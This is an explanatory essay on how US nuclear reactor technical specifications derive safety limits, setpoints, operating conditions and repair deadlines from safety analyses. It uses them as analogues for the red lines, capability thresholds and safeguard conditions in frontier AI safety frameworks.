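# Nuclear technical specifications and limiting conditions for operation as analogues for AI red lines

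## What are technical specifications, and what would count as their equivalent for AI?

Technical specifications are the part of a nuclear reactor's operating license that sets the reactor's limits, the tests its operators must carry out, and what they must do when something is out of order. In the United States, they form Appendix A to the license (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, must approve them. They are very exact, giving pressures in pounds per square inch, water depths in feet and repair times in hours.

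Developers of advanced AI, and the governments that regulate them, have started to write limits too. Some of these limits forbid a behavior outright, and others require stronger precautions once a model reaches some level of ability. The reactor documents show what a precise limit contains and what engineers need to know before they can write one, even though an AI model is not much like a reactor.

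### A reactor in outline

The examples here come mostly from the pressurized water reactor, one of the two kinds in commercial use in the United States. Manufacturers stack ceramic pellets of uranium fuel in 12-foot tubes of zirconium alloy (the cladding), weld the tubes shut and bundle them into assemblies, as the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual* describes. A core holds 150 to 200 assemblies, according to the NRC. Splitting uranium atoms heats the fuel and leaves radioactive fragments, called fission products, inside it. Pumps that each move about 100,000 gallons a minute push water through the core. This water carries the heat to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure of the water in the core so that it stays liquid.

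Three barriers stand between the fission products and the public: the cladding, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment, a steel-lined concrete building with walls three to five feet thick.

When a measured quantity such as coolant pressure reaches a preset value, the protection system "trips" the reactor. Control rods drop into the core, absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. But fission products keep decaying and producing enough heat to damage the fuel unless something removes it, according to another chapter of the NRC's *Reactor Concepts Manual*. So a reactor that is off still needs water, pumps and electricity. The main pumps run on power from the grid, and diesel generators can power the emergency pumps if the grid fails. Each pumped emergency cooling system has two pumps, although one would be enough.

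Most of this emergency equipment does nothing on an ordinary day. A plant with a broken emergency pump would produce as much electricity as before, and nobody would know the pump was broken without testing it. Much of the technical specifications addresses this problem.

### What the rule requires

The legal basis for technical specifications is 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that dates from December 17, 1968. It lists the categories of items that the specifications must include. The examples below come from the 2021 edition of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*. Owners of Westinghouse reactors adapt this template, and many of the numbers differ from plant to plant as a result.

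A **safety limit** bounds a process variable, such as a temperature or a pressure, to protect one of the barriers. In the template, coolant pressure must not exceed 2,735 pounds per square inch (psi). If it does while the reactor is running, the crew has one hour to bring the pressure back within the limit and shut the reactor down. The owner must then notify the NRC and establish the cause, and cannot restart the reactor until the Commission authorizes it.

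The same category includes **trip setpoints** ("limiting safety system settings" in the rule), the values at which automatic protection acts. If a variable has a safety limit, its setpoint must trigger automatic action early enough to correct the problem before the plant exceeds the limit. The template sets the high-pressure trip at 2,385 psi, 350 psi below the safety limit.

A **limiting condition for operation** (LCO) is the lowest functional capability or performance level of equipment that safe operation requires. In practice, LCOs also cover some process variables, such as the water level during refueling. While a crew moves used fuel inside the containment, the water must stand at least 23 feet above the rim of the reactor vessel. If the level is too low, the crew stops moving fuel immediately. A **surveillance requirement** is a test, calibration or inspection that shows whether the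 plant is meeting its limits and conditions. The one for this LCO is a check of the water level, every 24 hours in the template's default version.

Many LCOs require a piece of equipment to be "operable", which the template defines strictly. The equipment must be able to perform its specified safety function, and so must everything it depends on, including power, cooling, lubrication and instruments. For example, a pump with no faults of its own is not operable if it has lost its cooling water.

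Two further categories cover things that rarely change. **Design features** are parts of the plant's construction that would affect safety if altered, such as the core's 157 fuel assemblies. **Administrative controls** cover staffing, procedures, records and reporting. One requires a radiation protection technician on site whenever fuel is in the reactor, but allows the post to be vacant for up to two hours.

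The license applicant proposes the specifications and must attach a summary of the reasons for them. The Commission can add others it thinks appropriate. Once the Commission approves the specifications, they become an attachment to the license, according to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text.

Neither side is free to pick the numbers, though, because under the rule the specifications "will be derived from the analyses and evaluation included in the safety analysis report". A safety analysis is the set of calculations and evidence showing that the plant withstands a defined list of accidents. In the training manual's example for a boiling water reactor, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psi, that pressure becomes the limit. The two documents are so closely tied that, for an older license with no designated specifications, the Code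 of Federal Regulations treats the entire safety analysis report as the technical specifications.

Since 1995 the rule has also determined which items must have an LCO. There are four grounds:

- the item is an instrument that alerts the control room to serious degradation of the coolant boundary;
- an accident analysis takes the item as one of its starting conditions;
- the analysis counts on the item to limit the accident;
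- operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment (a model that estimates how often accidents occur) has shown the item to matter for public safety.

An engineer needs an accident analysis to apply the tests about starting conditions and the equipment relied on, but can add a component to the list because of operating experience without one.

### Red lines, thresholds and LCOs

Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day and the systems built on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability alone, with no fixed amount of training computation, because the boundary keeps moving. A red line is an AI behavior, capability or use that someone has declared unacceptable under any circumstances. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures such as misuse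 filters, access restrictions and security controls. Developers publish their thresholds, and what follows when a model reaches one, in policies known as frontier safety frameworks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as built on thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy in which reaching a threshold signals that risk has risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that the company needs to upgrade them, although only one of the thresholds had a precise quantitative definition.

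A red line resembles a safety limit more than any other reactor category. Both mark a condition that nobody may enter for any reason, and both require a stop if someone does. But a safety limit protects a barrier, so engineers set it short of the point where they expect the barrier to fail. A red line often marks the unacceptable act itself, so the harm may already have happened by the time anyone observes a crossing.

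An LCO, by contrast, concerns the state of the protection, and it applies even when nothing is wrong with the reactor. Lochbaum works through the LCO for the accumulators, four tanks of borated water under nitrogen pressure that empty into the reactor vessel if a large pipe breaks. The plant needs four because the accident analysis assumes that one tank's water will pour out through the break, and the other three are enough. If the boron concentration in one tank is wrong, the crew has 72 hours to correct it. For any other fault in one tank, the crew has 24 hours. If the fault isn't corrected in time, the crew must shut the reactor down within another six hours. If two tanks are unavailable, the crew gets no repair period and must shut the reactor down within seven hours. The license sets these responses in advance according to how much protection the plant has lost, and they apply even though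 no pipe has broken and the reactor is not close to any safety limit.

An equivalent for AI would be a condition on safeguards. Suppose a developer offers the public a model that could give real help to someone building a weapon. A limiting condition for operation might require a working misuse filter and a recent test of it. If the filter failed, the developer would have a stated number of hours to restore it before having to withdraw access. A red line against helping to build weapons does not specify what the developer must do when the filter fails.

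Capability thresholds fit neither category exactly. They most closely resemble a reactor's change of mode. The specifications define six modes, from power operation to refueling, and each LCO applies only in some of them. For example, a plant needs its accumulators at full power but not in cold shutdown. Similarly, reaching a capability threshold brings further requirements into force. But the threshold doesn't specify how anyone shows, day by day, that those requirements are being met, or what happens in the hours after one lapses.

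According to SAIOP, a proposal cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a capability threshold cannot by itself stop an AI from going rogue, and developers also need a "safe operating limit" set along five dimensions: capability, behavior, society, governance and ethics. The term resembles the language of reactor manuals. But operators can check a limit only if they can measure what it limits, and it is hard to see what they would measure for society or ethics.

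### How AI researchers have used the nuclear comparison

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons and diplomacy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, August 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Much of this literature is about deterrence and arms control, early attempts to put atomic energy under international control, or whether AI needs a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Several authors propose controlling advanced chips the way states control fissile material.

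Domestic safety regulation is the newest and most practical part of the field. Wasil and colleagues, for example, recommend "affirmative safety", which requires a developer to show that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Judge and colleagues want a single outside body with a clear mandate for oversight. Ortega wants developers to decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. Hatz finds this group of works quite optimistic about building on proven frameworks. The lessons the review collects do not include technical specifications and LCOs, even though a reactor's operators work under these documents every day.

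Critics object that the two domains are too different. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, outsiders struggle to verify what those companies do, and there is no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences but answers that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss, and show where a policy that succeeded for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

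This is a good defense of loose comparisons, but affirmative safety requires a closer one. A developer can show that a risk is below a threshold only if someone can estimate the risk and has reason to trust the estimate. Reactor engineers have validated models for much of what they limit, meaning that they have compared the models' predictions with experiment or experience over the range in which they use them, and know the error.

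One LCO applies to the predictions used to design the core. In the NRC template, the core's measured reactivity (how far the chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself) must stay within 1% of the predicted value. The crew compares the two after each refueling, before going to power, and again as the fuel burns. If the difference is larger, the owner has seven days to re-evaluate the core design and the safety analysis, decide whether the core is fit for continued operation, and set suitable restrictions. If the owner doesn't finish in time, the crew must shut the reactor down within six hours. This requirement can apply even when every pump and valve works, because the core is not behaving as the model predicted and the other limits in the license rest on similar calculations.

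Can the developers and regulators of frontier AI write limits of the same precision without a validated model of how the harm arises?

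## How does a safety analysis become a number that operators can check?

### The glovebox

Workers handle plutonium in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with long gloves built into the walls. If too much plutonium collects in one place, it can start a chain reaction and expose anyone nearby to a burst of radiation. So someone has to set a limit on how much plutonium each box may hold.

*Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example of a box that analysis shows can safely hold four canisters of plutonium. No one can demonstrate that five would be safe, so the safety limit is four. But workers may have only one canister in the box at a time, unless the job requires more. A design-basis limit of two covers foreseeable faults, and the plant needs safety measures that keep a third canister out.

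Nobody in this example knows how many canisters would start a chain reaction; it might be five or nine. The safety limit is the largest number that has been shown to be safe, so people can set it without knowing where harm begins. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to write limits for AI, where the point of harm is very hard to locate. But someone still has to show that four canisters are safe, and physicists can do this because they have models of how neutrons multiply in plutonium and have checked them against experiments.

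The gap between the numbers leaves room for mistakes. A worker who brings in a second canister has broken a rule but done no damage. It would take three more canisters to reach a state that nobody has shown to be safe.

ONR would normally give the highest safety grade to the one-canister rule and to the measures that keep extra canisters out. The limit of four may have a lower grade because workers would come near it only after several things had gone wrong, whereas they decide every day whether to bring in another canister.

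Margins like these are possible only if the analysis supports enough canisters. If it supported only two, the design-basis limit and the safety limit would both be two, and the owner would have to show that the remaining defenses were good enough.

Whether plutonium sustains a chain reaction depends on its mass and arrangement, and on nearby materials that slow neutrons or reflect them back. Workers don't have to assess these factors themselves; they only have to check that no more than one item is present.

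### How high may the pressure go?

The limit on coolant pressure is set the same way, but it takes more steps, and operators read a gauge instead of counting. Engineers designed the coolant system of the standard Westinghouse plant for 2,500 psi absolute, measured from a vacuum. A gauge reads zero at atmospheric pressure, about 14.7 psi, so it shows the same pressure as roughly 2,485 psi gauge (psig), the unit the specifications use.

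The NRC publishes an explanatory volume, called the Bases, alongside its template. The 2005 revision traces the safety limit to an engineering code. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers lets the pressure in a reactor vessel rise to 110% of design pressure during a transient, meaning a temporary disturbance. A separate standard allows 120% in the pipes, valves and fittings. The stricter figure governs the whole system:

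2,500 × 1.10 = 2,750 psi absolute

2,750 − 14.7 ≈ 2,735 psig

The safety limit is therefore 110% of design pressure, but the sum comes out exactly only in absolute pressure.

A physical test also supports this number. Before the first fuel is loaded, the code requires a water-pressure test of every component in the coolant system at 125% of design pressure, or 3,125 psi absolute. The safety limit is 375 psi lower. The test is unusually direct evidence for a limit, because the owner takes the actual equipment well past it, with nothing radioactive inside, and sees whether it holds. The code requires further pressure tests once the plant is operating.

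Engineers also have to calculate how high the pressure would go when something fails, because a limit does not stop it from rising. They size the main safety valves for a complete loss of load, in which the turbine suddenly stops taking steam and the reactor does not trip in direct response. Heat that was leaving through the steam generators stays in the coolant, which expands and compresses the steam in the pressurizer.

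Analysts make this calculation deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the safety valves on the steam side open at their settings and that the steam generators keep receiving water, but that no control system acts. They therefore leave out several ways a real plant can hold the pressure down, including a cold-water spray in the pressurizer and a pair of power-operated relief valves.

In normal operation, these uncredited devices do nearly all the pressure control. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, describes the sequence as pressure rises from its normal 2,235 psig. The heaters that keep the pressurizer hot reduce their output. The spray valves begin to open at 2,260 psig and are fully open at 2,310. The relief valves open at 2,335 to keep the pressure from reaching 2,385. If two of the four pressure transmitters register more than 2,385, the reactor trips.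 If the pressure still keeps rising, three spring-loaded safety valves open.

The training manual also describes how the design separates routine control from protection. An operator can use a control-room knob to set the target pressure anywhere between 1,700 and 2,500 psig, and the heaters and spray will adjust the pressure to match, but the trip setpoint does not change. The control and protection circuits share transmitters, but isolation amplifiers prevent changes on the control side from affecting the protection side. The operator also cannot block the high-pressure trip.

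### The room for instrument error

In the accident calculation, analysts assume that the reactor trips at a particular pressure, called the analytical limit or safety analysis limit. If the reactor actually tripped at a higher pressure, the calculation would understate the peak pressure. Since every instrument has some error, engineers set the actual trip below this limit.

*Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems* (Reagan, Tuley and colleagues, 2000) calculates the allowance for error at Unit 2 of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania. The analytical limit is 2,405 psig and the setpoint is 2,375 psig, so the allowance is 30 psi, or 3.75% of the instrument's 800 psi span.

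Those 30 psi have to cover many small errors. The sensor drifts between calibrations, and its reading shifts with room temperature. The electronics that process the signal have errors of their own, as does the test equipment technicians use for calibration. Westinghouse combines the independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because it is very unlikely that all of them would be at their worst at the same moment and in the same direction. As an invented example, independent errors of 3 psi and 4 psi combine to 5 psi, where simple addition would give 7.

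The method treats errors differently if they have a common cause. Technicians measure a sensor's drift with a test gauge, and they use the same kind of gauge to calibrate the sensor. If the gauge reads high, both results are off. So the engineers add the gauge's error to the drift before squaring, and add it again to the calibration error. Errors that always push in a known direction, called biases, go on at the end in full. In outline, the calculation is:

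total error = √[A² + B² + (gauge + drift)² + (gauge + calibration)² + …] + biases

where A and B stand for errors that are independent of all the others.

Grouping related errors noticeably changes the total. Tuley and Miller (1984) calculated the sensor error for a water-level instrument with and without grouping in *Westinghouse Setpoint Methodology for Protection Systems*, an earlier report for the Comanche Peak plant. The total was 1.32% of span when they treated every error as independent and 1.66% when they added the related errors first.

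Westinghouse developed the method after the NRC asked several utilities in 1977 how they had arrived at their setpoints. Tuley and Miller acknowledge that a direct benefit was more margin than simply adding the errors would have left. An owner who uses the statistical method can run closer to the analytical limit or show more margin at the same setpoint. This is justified only if the errors are independent and stay as small as the engineers assumed.

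Beaver Valley's owner therefore has to keep checking the instruments. Technicians record each instrument's value before and after any adjustment, and plant staff review the trend. Reagan and colleagues calculated a smaller total error because the owner had committed to this review. They believe the result covers the true error with 95% probability at 95% confidence, a standard also used for the limit on boiling. For every trip they examined, some margin remained after they subtracted the calculated error. The public version of their report omits the individual error values, which Westinghouse treats as proprietary, so outsiders can follow the method but cannot repeat the calculation.

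Technicians also need to know how far a setpoint can stray before a test counts as a failure. They cannot set the trip to exactly 2,375 psig every time. The calibration tolerance is 0.5% of span:

0.005 × 800 psi = 4 psi

2,375 + 4 = 2,379 psig

This higher figure is the "allowable value". If technicians find the trip acting above 2,379 psig, they have to evaluate the instrument and recalibrate it. In the sample specifications for Beaver Valley, the allowable value is legally the limiting safety system setting, and the setpoint is the target.

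The table lists the full sequence of pressures from highest to lowest. The values are for the standard plant, except the analytical limit, which comes from Beaver Valley 2 and corresponds to that plant's setpoint of 2,375 psig, not the standard plant's 2,385 psig.

| Pressure (psig) | What it marks | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,110 | Pressure test before the first fuel load | 125% of design pressure |
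| 2,735 | Safety limit | 110% of design pressure |
| About 2,485 | Design pressure | 2,500 psi absolute |
| 2,405 (Beaver Valley 2) | Analytical limit | Trip pressure assumed in the accident analysis |
| 2,396 | Allowable value | Highest acceptable trip pressure in a test |
| 2,385 | Trip setpoint | Analytical limit minus an allowance for instrument error |
| 2,335 | Relief valves open | Control system, with no credit in the analysis |
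| 2,260 to 2,310 | Spray valves open progressively | Control system, with no credit in the analysis |
| 2,235 | Normal operating pressure | Target set by the operators |

The gap below the trip setpoint gives the control system a chance to correct a disturbance before the reactor shuts down. The gap between the setpoint and the analytical limit allows for instrument errors. The gap between the analytical limit and the safety limit leaves room for the pressure to keep rising while the control rods fall and the safety valves relieve it. The gap between the safety limit and the test pressure allows for errors in the engineers' estimate of the steel's strength.

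A developer who sets an AI capability threshold "conservatively" below a dangerous level would need a similar breakdown to justify the margin. Part of it would have to cover the difference between a test score and what the model can really do, and part would have to cover any growth in ability between the test and the developer's response.

### The margin to boiling crisis

The pressure limit protects the vessel and pipes. The cladding around the fuel needs a different kind of limit because the main danger to it is a sudden change in how water boils.

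Small bubbles can form on the hottest cladding during normal operation, and the flowing water sweeps them away. This process, called nucleate boiling, removes heat so well that the cladding surface stays only slightly hotter than the coolant's boiling point. If a rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a film of steam, which carries heat away poorly, so the cladding temperature jumps. Engineers call this transition departure from nucleate boiling, or boiling crisis. According to the NRC, the hot zirconium cladding may then react with water and oxidize into a weaker form, which can fail and release fission products into the coolant.

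They express the distance from it as a ratio:

departure from nucleate boiling ratio = heat flux at which boiling crisis is predicted ÷ actual heat flux

Heat flux is the rate at which heat passes through each unit area of the cladding surface. If the crisis would begin at twice the present heat flux, the ratio is 2. The template sets the safety limit at a ratio of at least 1.17 and specifies two equations, WRB-1 and WRB-2, for predicting the crisis.

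These equations are correlations, which means engineers fitted them to measurements instead of deriving them from theory. The experiments use bundles of electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel. Researchers pump water past the rods at the pressures, temperatures and flow rates of a reactor and gradually raise the power. When a sensor in one of the rods detects a sudden rise in temperature, which marks the start of the crisis, they record the conditions. They repeat this for many combinations of pressure, flow and bundle design, then fit an equation to the results.

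The equation is valid only for the range of conditions and the kinds of fuel tested, so the limit has to specify its correlations. A different correlation would have a different error and would therefore need a different number.

If the correlation were perfect, the limit could be 1.0. In practice, some rods reach the crisis a little earlier than predicted and others a little later. Engineers therefore look at the ratio of measured to predicted heat flux in all the tests. Suppose that this ratio has an average *m* and a standard deviation *s*, the usual measure of scatter. In its simplest form, the limit is:

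limit = 1 ÷ (*m* − *k* × *s*)

The multiplier *k* comes from statistical tables. If the scatter follows a bell curve that the engineers know exactly, 95% of cases lie above *m* − 1.645*s*. But they know the scatter only from a limited number of tests, whose results might by chance have been better than usual. So they use a somewhat larger *k*, which has to increase as the number of tests decreases.

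The criterion in the Bases requires at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod in the core does not reach boiling crisis during normal operation or an expected disturbance. Every other rod has more margin. The probability accounts for variation from one case to the next, and the confidence level accounts for how well a limited set of tests has revealed that variation.

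If the correlation is right on average, the 1.17 limit allows for a crisis that begins at 1/1.17, or about 85.5%, of the predicted heat flux. With a large number of tests, *k* is about 1.7, which would put the scatter between 8% and 9%. The 0.17 is in effect the correlation's known error, written into the license. Nobody could have calculated it without the experiments, because there is no way to know how much to add to a prediction without a record of past errors.

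### Turning the ratio into something measurable

When a safety limit applies to a quantity that control room gauges don't show, ONR advises owners to restate it as pressures and temperatures that operators can measure. ONR's example of such a quantity is the heat flux at the hottest point on the hottest rod.

The American template does this partly with a chart in each plant's core operating limits report, which shows the permitted combinations of reactor power, coolant temperature and coolant pressure. At these combinations, the calculated ratio stays above its limit and the center of the fuel stays below its melting point, for which the template has a separate safety limit. Fresh fuel must stay below 5,080°F at the center, because a pellet that melts there expands and can break the cladding. This limit falls by 58°F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy produced per metric ton of uranium.

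A disturbance can develop too fast for anyone to consult a chart, so the protection system recalculates one of its own setpoints continuously. It measures how much the coolant heats up on its way through the core, a temperature difference that rises with power. Leaving out the terms that correct for time delays, the reactor trips if this difference exceeds:

ΔT₀ × [K₁ − K₂(T − T′) + K₃(P − P′) − f]

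Here ΔT₀ is the temperature difference at full power, T is the average coolant temperature and P is the pressure. T′ and P′ are their normal values, and the K terms are constants from the plant's analysis. The last term, f, adjusts for an uneven split of power between the top and bottom of the core. If the coolant gets hotter or the pressure drops, water boils more readily, and the permitted temperature difference shrinks. Each of the four protection channels has its own calculator for this limit, according to the NRC.

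The formula also shows that low pressure is dangerous. The template has a low-pressure trip at 1,900 psig to guard against boiling crisis. Operators therefore work between two trips nearly 500 psi apart, the higher protecting the pipes and the lower mainly protecting the fuel.

### Which items need a condition

Accident calculations depend on assumptions about the state of the plant. An analyst who calculates the margin to boiling crisis has to start from some pressure, temperature and flow. If the plant is really running at a lower pressure than that, the answer is wrong before the accident begins. The four criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations turn assumptions of this kind into LCOs. In brief, they cover:

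1. instruments that warn of damage to the coolant boundary, such as leak detectors, which can show that a pipe is deteriorating before it breaks;
2. starting conditions of an accident analysis, such as pressure, temperature and flow, which one LCO in the template keeps within the values the analysts assumed;
3. equipment on the "primary success path", the chain that the analysis relies on to limit an accident, such as the accumulators;
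4. anything else whose importance to safety has emerged from experience or from a probabilistic risk assessment.

Applying the criteria about starting conditions and the success path means reading the accident analysis line by line and asking, for each assumption, what would have to be true of the plant and whether it could stop being true without anyone noticing. The reasons for each resulting condition are on record, so an inspector can trace a temperature limit in the license back to a particular calculation. ONR calls this link a "golden thread" and tells its inspectors to be suspicious of operating rules that managers have introduced without support from the safety case.

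Deciding which components need an LCO takes the whole set of analyses, because a component can be unnecessary in one accident and essential in another. For example, analysts give the pressurizer's relief valves no credit in the overpressure calculation, so that calculation provides no reason for an LCO, but the template has one for them. It also has an LCO on protection against high pressure at low temperature, which the same valves can provide. For that purpose they open at a much lower pressure, with settings of 425 and 475 psig in the NRC's training manual, compared with 2,335 psig at normal operating temperature.

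Most frontier safety frameworks start with a list of dangerous capabilities. To apply the reactor criteria, a developer would instead start with its own argument that a model is safe to release and identify the assumptions in that argument. The developer might have assumed that a misuse filter catches a certain share of harmful requests, or that nobody outside the company has a copy of the model. Each assumption would then need a condition and a way to check that the condition is met.

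### A condition on the model itself

An owner can meet all of these conditions and still be wrong if the calculations behind them do not describe the actual core. LCO 3.1.2 addresses this by requiring measured reactivity to stay within 1% of prediction.

Reactivity describes how the number of neutrons changes from one generation to the next. Engineers write the ratio between successive generations as *k* (unrelated to the statistical multiplier above). When *k* is 1, the chain reaction is steady. Measured reactivity may differ from the prediction by at most 1% of *k*.

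Because a reactor running at constant power always has a *k* of 1, the crew looks for a discrepancy by comparing the conditions needed to hold the reactor steady with those the designers calculated. They mainly compare the amount of boron, a neutron absorber, in the coolant. If the core needs more boron than predicted, the fuel is more reactive than the designers thought, and other safety figures could also be wrong. The shutdown margin, for example, is smaller than expected. This margin is the amount by which the control rods would hold the reaction below the self-sustaining level after a trip.

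When the difference exceeds 1%, the owner has seven days to restore its grounds for trusting the safety analysis. The reactor can stay at power during that time, so the NRC evidently treats a mismatch as a reason to doubt the margins rather than proof that they are gone.

The 1% is also unusual in applying to every plant. The NRC puts square brackets around most of the numbers in its template, including the pressure limit of 2,735 psig and the boiling ratio of 1.17, to show that each plant should substitute its own. The 1% has no brackets, so under the template even plants with different limits have to meet the same standard of agreement between prediction and measurement.

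The total error could in principle approach 2% without breaching the condition, because the crew may adjust the predictions to match their measurements during the first 60 days' worth of full-power operation after refueling. Later comparisons, made every 31 full-power days in the template's default version, use the adjusted predictions. An initial error of just under 1% can therefore drop out of these comparisons, which then show only new divergence. Allowing this is arguably reasonable, since a constant offset is less worrying than a gap that grows as the fuel burns.

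An AI developer could do something similar by writing down, before testing a new model, how well it expects the model to perform on tests of dangerous abilities. If the results fell outside a stated band, the developer would have a fixed number of days to re-examine its safety case. Choosing the band would be the hard part. Reactor designers can use a 1% limit because they have predicted and measured the behavior of many similar cores. An AI developer would need its own record of predictions and results before it could choose a meaningful figure.

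LCO 3.1.2 also covers only part of what the safety analysis predicts. It compares calculation with measurement in a core that is running normally, and agreement there does not show that the calculations for a broken pipe are right. Owners cannot routinely break a pipe to check those calculations, and regulators in the 1970s had to write the rule for emergency cooling before anyone had validated the models.

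## What must operators do when a condition is not met, and how long do they have?

Every plant sometimes fails to meet an LCO, because equipment breaks or technicians have to take it apart for maintenance. That alone does not violate the license. Under the NRC's template, the crew complies if it carries out the required actions within their completion times, and it can usually stop those actions once the equipment works again.

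The time allowed varies widely. If the shutdown margin is too small, the crew has 15 minutes to start adding boron to the coolant. For some broken equipment, it has several days.

The time limit for a repair starts when someone discovers the problem, which may be long after the problem began. The template's default interval for checking that a standby diesel generator starts is 31 days. A fault that arises at a random moment between two tests will have existed for about 15 days, on average, when the next test reveals it. The crew then has 72 hours to repair it. The interval between tests can therefore affect how long a plant goes without protection much more than the repair deadline does. Similarly, if an AI misuse filter is tested only once a month, it could be broken for weeks before a repair deadline of a few hours even starts to run.

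### Losing sources of electricity

LCO 3.8.1 covers the alternating-current power supply for emergency equipment while the reactor is running. A typical plant must have two independent circuits from the grid and two diesel generators. The emergency equipment comes in duplicate sets called trains. The plant can still perform the minimum safety functions after losing one train, according to *AC Sources*, an older edition of the Bases for this LCO.

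The table gives the template's default times.

| Out of service | Time to restore | What else the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| One grid circuit | 72 hours | Check the other circuit within 1 hour, then every 8 hours |
| One diesel generator | 72 hours | Check the grid circuits within 1 hour, then every 8 hours; within 24 hours, rule out a shared fault in the other generator or test that it starts |
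| Both grid circuits | 24 hours to restore one | Look for equipment whose duplicate is also out of service |
| One grid circuit and one diesel generator | 12 hours to restore either | If a train has no power at all, follow the LCO on power distribution too |
| Both diesel generators | 2 hours to restore one | Nothing further |
| One automatic load sequencer | 12 hours | Nothing further |
| Three or more power sources | None | Begin the default shutdown immediately |

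The sequencer connects emergency equipment to a generator in stages. A plant can leave this condition out if a failed sequencer would affect only its own generator.

When a power source fails, the crew must also check whether the equipment it supplies has a working backup. Suppose generator A, which powers emergency pump A, fails while pump B, which runs on generator B, is already broken. Pump A still works on grid power, but if the grid failed, the plant would have neither pump. The crew has four hours from discovering this combination to declare pump A inoperable. It must then follow the LCO for the pumps, which has its own deadlines. If the failed power source is one grid circuit instead of a generator, the crew has 24 hours to make the declaration, and if both circuits are out, it has 12.

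If the crew misses a restoration deadline, it must bring the reactor to hot standby within 6 hours and hot shutdown within 12. In hot standby the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still at 350°F or more. In hot shutdown the coolant is between 200°F and 350°F, and in cold shutdown it is cooler than that.

### Where the hours come from

The times of 72, 24, 12 and 2 hours date back to at least 1974, when the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, gave reasons for them in its guide *Availability of Electric Power Sources*.

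A plant that has lost one power source can still shut down safely and handle an accident, but it has no spare for that kind of supply. Grid circuits are available more of the time than diesel generators, which makes losing one more serious, but crews usually find and fix a circuit fault much faster. The Commission's staff judged that these two effects roughly cancel out, and gave both cases 72 hours. The exception is a circuit lost to something like an ice storm or forest fire, which takes longer to repair and could bring down the second circuit too. In that case, the plant should act as if it had lost both circuits.

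When both circuits from the grid are lost, the diesel generators are still intact, and the plant's designers had assumed that a pipe might break while the grid was down. The staff thought this justified allowing 24 hours.

The staff shortened the time limit to 12 hours for the loss of one circuit and one generator. Two different kinds of supply remain, which seems safer, but both may feed the same distribution equipment, where a single failure could cut off all the emergency power. The diesel supply also no longer has a spare.

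If both diesel generators are out of service, the plant depends entirely on the grid. Shutting down at once could make the grid unstable, because the plant also supplies power to it. If the grid then failed, the plant would have no alternating current. Waiting is also dangerous, because the plant's turbine generator might trip unexpectedly and have the same effect. The staff settled on a limit of two hours. In that time the crew tries to repair a diesel generator, and the grid's dispatcher prepares for the shutdown by raising output at other plants or disconnecting some customers.

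The guide therefore tells owners to weigh the risk of an immediate shutdown against the risk of continuing to operate. If continuing for a while is safer, a plant can also wait for a time of day when demand is low and the grid is more stable.

The original guidance was stricter than the table suggests. A plant could use the full 72 hours only if the grid could withstand one more failure. Otherwise it had to reduce power to the lowest stable level and could stay there for at most 48 hours. The time limits covered only repairs; owners were supposed to do planned maintenance on power sources while the reactor was shut down. A plant that missed a deadline had to go to cold shutdown, whereas this LCO now requires only hot shutdown.

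The staff ranked the situations in the guide by how much protection was left, considered how quickly crews could restore it, and allowed less time when less protection remained. The guide contains no calculated frequency of accidents, and an AI developer could similarly rank failures of its safeguards without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. But the developer would need to know which safeguards can substitute for each other. Reactor designers can treat one train as enough because they have analyzed what it must do in an accident.

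### The default rule

Nobody can list every combination of failures in advance, so the template has a general rule, LCO 3.0.3, for those it does not list. The rule applies when the crew has not met an LCO and has not completed the actions for it, when no listed action fits the situation, or when a listed action requires the crew to follow LCO 3.0.3. This rule sets the seven-hour shutdown for a plant with two unavailable accumulators.

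The crew must start preparing to shut down within 1 hour. It must reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37, all counted from the same moment. The crew may stop the shutdown partway if it fixes the problem.

If a plant is already shut down, a separate rule generally bars the crew from starting up into a mode where an LCO applies unless the plant meets that LCO. The rule allows exceptions when the required actions would let the plant operate indefinitely with the fault, when the particular specification permits the startup, or when the owner has assessed the risk and found the startup acceptable.

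*Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback* (Mann, 2021), written for a task force of reactor owners, traces the history of the default rule. Pressurized water reactors originally had to reach hot standby within one hour. A 1980 NRC letter changed this to one hour to prepare, followed by six hours to reach hot standby. According to slides that the task force presented to the NRC, the preparation hour entered the template without explanation. A 1987 letter later gave the reason, which was that the operator needs time to coordinate with the grid's dispatcher.

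The task force wants to extend the one-hour limit to 24 hours when the problem is unplanned and the owner assesses and manages the risk. Mann argues that people make more mistakes when they have to hurry, and that most of the affected equipment is on standby, so its loss does not disturb a running reactor. Immediate shutdowns are also rare. Between 2010 and 2020, owners reported 52 shutdowns required by the specifications in about 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly one per reactor every 19 years. Crews practice these shutdowns in simulators but seldom perform one at a real reactor.

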